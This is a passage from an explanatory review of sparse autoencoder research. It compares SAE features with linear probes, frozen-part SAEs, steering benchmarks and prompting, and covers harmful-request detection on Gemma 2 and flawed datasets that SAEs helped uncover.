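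Newer SAE designs may be slightly better for probing. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the average result rose a little with publication date, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained the probes on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others.

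They also made some harmless prompts look harmful. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while a new test prompt might ask for synonyms of the request's key words.

A linear probe had a perfect AUROC on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on new kinds. Probes on a single SAE feature did clearly worse. Probes on several features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts but fell further behind on new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that can use the whole vector. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

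One reason is that the SAEs lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, this lowered the probe's score by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on new ones. This probe could use the whole reconstruction, so a limit on the number of features can't explain the lower scores.

The team also considered explanations that would apply even if the SAE weren't faulty. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. An SAE may also represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as relevant ones, in which case a probe trained on a few features wouldn't necessarily rely on the relevant ones. The team came to doubt that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompts.

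Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority after this result and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). But they still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

SAE features could be worse than probes for classification and still be the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

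They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by summing a random selection of them, about 20 on average, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. For each true direction, they recorded its cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction.

In the first version of the data, every true feature was equally common. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction.

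In the second version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million data points to 6 in a hundred, which is closer to what researchers see in real SAEs. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

A small example shows how an SAE can rebuild vectors well with the wrong features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71):

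| Vector | True features present | SAE features needed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First | First and second |
| (0, 1) | Second | First and third |
| (1, 1) | Both | First |

The SAE can rebuild all three vectors to within rounding error, never using more than two features. But none of its directions has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any true feature. Explained variance would be close to 100%, while recovery would be zero at a cosine cutoff of 0.8.

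Korznikov and colleagues argue that it should be even harder to recover features from real activations, because real features are correlated and their artificial ones were independent. But the artificial data may be harder in another respect, because its features interfere with one another more. About 20 active features share only 100 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.1. An SAE with an L0 of 50 on Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, where the typical cosine is around 0.02. The recovery rates are therefore not estimates of how many true features an SAE trained on real activations finds.

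The gap between reconstruction and recovery also appeared on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, every SAE explained at least 77% of the variance, but the average best cosine similarity was only 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the others.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part:

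- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, the decoder directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The encoder again trains normally.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder can adapt.

The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, mainly with activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and each had 73,728 features. If the usual metrics measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher on them.

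They measured explained variance and automatic label scores, and also ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks. Sparse probing selects the one or five features that best separate two classes, then measures how accurately a probe classifies examples using only those features. Causal editing tries to change one fact, such as "Paris is in France", without changing others. The researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

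These are the average results of three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

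According to the paper's summary, frozen SAEs match trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these figures come from different frozen SAEs, and no single one in the table did as well as the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on one-feature probing.

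The word "match" is also too strong statistically. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They explained more variance in all 30. With only three runs per SAE, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

### What the frozen SAEs show about the metrics

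How surprising these scores are depends on which part of the SAE was random. Sparse probing and label scores both use feature activations, which the encoder produces. The frozen-decoder SAE had a fully trained encoder, so its good probing score shows that this test hardly depends on the decoder directions, not that random features detect concepts as well as learned ones.

The soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a new one at right angles to it. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions have cosines of around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with some useful direction would reflect a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but a looser match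 may be enough for these tests.

The experiments also included stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95 to the random start, the new part of each decoder direction can be at most 0.31 of its length, yet causal editing still scored 0.68 and one-feature probing 0.64. Evidently, decoder directions don't have to move far from their random start to reach these scores.

The frozen encoder is the strictest test of activations. Only about 30% of its features had a label score above 0.7, so label scores do reflect the difference. Its accuracy in one-feature probing was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, probably in large part because the feature was selected from so many. Among 73,728 random directions, a few will separate almost any two classes to some extent. A study that reports the best of many thousands of features should therefore also report the result for the best of equally many random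 ones.

Some of the causal editing results are weak evidence for or against SAE features. An edit that changes nothing would score close to 0 on making the intended change and close to 1 on leaving other facts alone, which averages to about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. The edits tested on those layers may have been ineffective for every SAE.

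The tests are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma 2 2B SAE with different random seeds. In one-feature probing, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE was smaller, at 0.03, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which reduces the noise.

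Chanin also saved SAEs at many points during training to see whether their scores improved. On two other SAEBench tests, which remove features and measure the effect on probes, scores could fall as training continued. When 500 features were removed, a barely trained SAE could score better than a finished one. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. With one-feature probing, a score difference of only 0.004 was enough to tell SAEs apart. This test would be worth repeating with frozen SAEs, since the sparse probing test in the table used just five groups of datasets.

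Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. If an SAE with random decoder directions scores 0.69, a trained SAE's score of 0.72 is weak evidence that its directions are the ones the model uses, though the trained SAE might still have found many of them. Developers of a new SAE could make a stronger case by training the frozen versions on the same data and showing, over several runs, that the new SAE clearly outperforms all of them.

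### Steering against prompting

The same question arises for steering, where the obvious alternative is to prompt the model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares SAE features with prompting, finetuning, difference-of-means directions and several other methods. It tests how well each method can bring a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

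A language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

```
score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)
```

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by producing nonsense that contains the concept, or a fluent answer that ignores it.

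In AxBench, prompting steered models best, followed by finetuning. Difference-of-means and similar directions were best at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either task.

This comparison put SAE features at a disadvantage because AxBench matched them to concepts using automatic Neuronpedia labels, which can be inaccurate. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to scores in any sport, its failure to steer the model towards baseball is partly due to the label.

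Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to remove this handicap. They took posts that users had tagged by topic from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each pair of feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag, using a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common the tag is. They dropped tags with few posts and features with little direct influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs.

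They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, choosing a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them. On several forums, the SAE features now scored about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights. The features still did worse than prompting.

Some details support the claim that labels and feature selection were part of the problem. The researchers adjusted their method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but the broad pattern was similar elsewhere. The features their method selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so choosing better features helped even without better labels. Dropping the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference.

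But the evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from the topics that best matched an SAE feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests that they were easier. Showing that SAE features perform as well as LoRA would require training LoRA on the same Stack Exchange topics.

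The selection also changes the question being tested. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE features steer well towards topics they match. But a company that wants its model to sound more apologetic needs a feature for that concept, and the SAE may not have one. AxBench is closer to the company's problem because it starts from a given list of concepts, although that list came from SAE feature labels.

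Prompting may be an unfair standard for interpretability research, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in products but can help test what a feature means. Prompting still works best for someone who only wants a certain kind of answer.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Since an SAE doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, its best use may be to suggest concepts they hadn't thought of. Even the studies with negative results on classification found examples of this.

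Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Their harmless prompts included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training the final probes. The linear probe that beat the SAE features had therefore benefited from an SAE, and the researchers doubt they would have noticed the question marks without it.

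Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

Another dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature's predictions repeatedly differed from these labels, and often seemed to be right when they did. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on those whose labels matched the vote.

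The researchers later found that ordinary probes could reveal the same problems. Logistic regression also flagged the mislabelled sentences. When the researchers ran the probe for ChatGPT's texts over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. An SAE still has practical advantages here, because it splits a difference between two groups into several features that a researcher can inspect one by one, and websites such as Neuronpedia already label many of these features.

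Such a discovery is also easy to check without the SAE. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that full stops matter, they can count the full stops themselves. So the doubts that frozen SAEs raise about learned features matter less here than they do for the claim that an SAE has revealed the model's own concepts. However, these examples don't fairly measure how much SAEs help. A good test would give one group of researchers an SAE and another group probes and text searches, allow both the same time, and compare how many real flaws they find in the same datasets.

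### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

These disputes reflect two views of what interpretability is for. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, to which Smith and colleagues belong, took a pragmatic view in its 2025 report. The team argued that researchers can debug a strange failure or detect deception without knowing all of a model's true features, so a rough tool is worth having if it helps with such tasks. On this view, researchers should judge an SAE by comparing it with well-made alternatives on a task that someone outside interpretability cares about. The team even suggested accepting somewhat worse SAEs if they take much less compute to train.

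Comparing sparse autoencoder features with simpler methods on specific tasks makes it hard for researchers to fool themselves for long. A method that repeatedly does worse than logistic regression isn't yet useful for classification, however convincing its features look. But the results depend heavily on the choice of task, and Smith and colleagues say they found it hard to know how much to conclude from a single success or failure. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a model's true features might improve only slightly on ordinary probes, so doing worse than a probe doesn't prove that the features are wrong.

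The more ambitious aim is full reverse-engineering, which means recovering the steps the model actually carries out. The argument for it is that a task-based test covers only the problems someone has thought to test for. A probe for deception finds the kinds of deception in its training examples, but a complete account of the model's computation could reveal a kind nobody had imagined. It could also explain why a behaviour occurs, and so whether it is likely to persist in a new situation.

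If researchers label, remove and steer individual sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as parts of a model's computation, those features have to correspond to something real in the model. Korznikov and colleagues reject the defense that groups of features might be meaningful even if single ones aren't, because most work with SAEs treats features one at a time.

Smith and colleagues think that current SAEs are far from finding a true set of concepts, and they aren't sure that such a set exists. But they say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that better training could fix, and they cite Matryoshka SAEs' progress on absorption as encouraging. The results on artificial data don't settle whether SAEs' flaws are fundamental. TopK SAEs recovered the true features in that data almost perfectly, so an SAE can find true features under favourable conditions. On real activations,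 however, TopK SAEs with frozen parts again scored close to fully trained ones.
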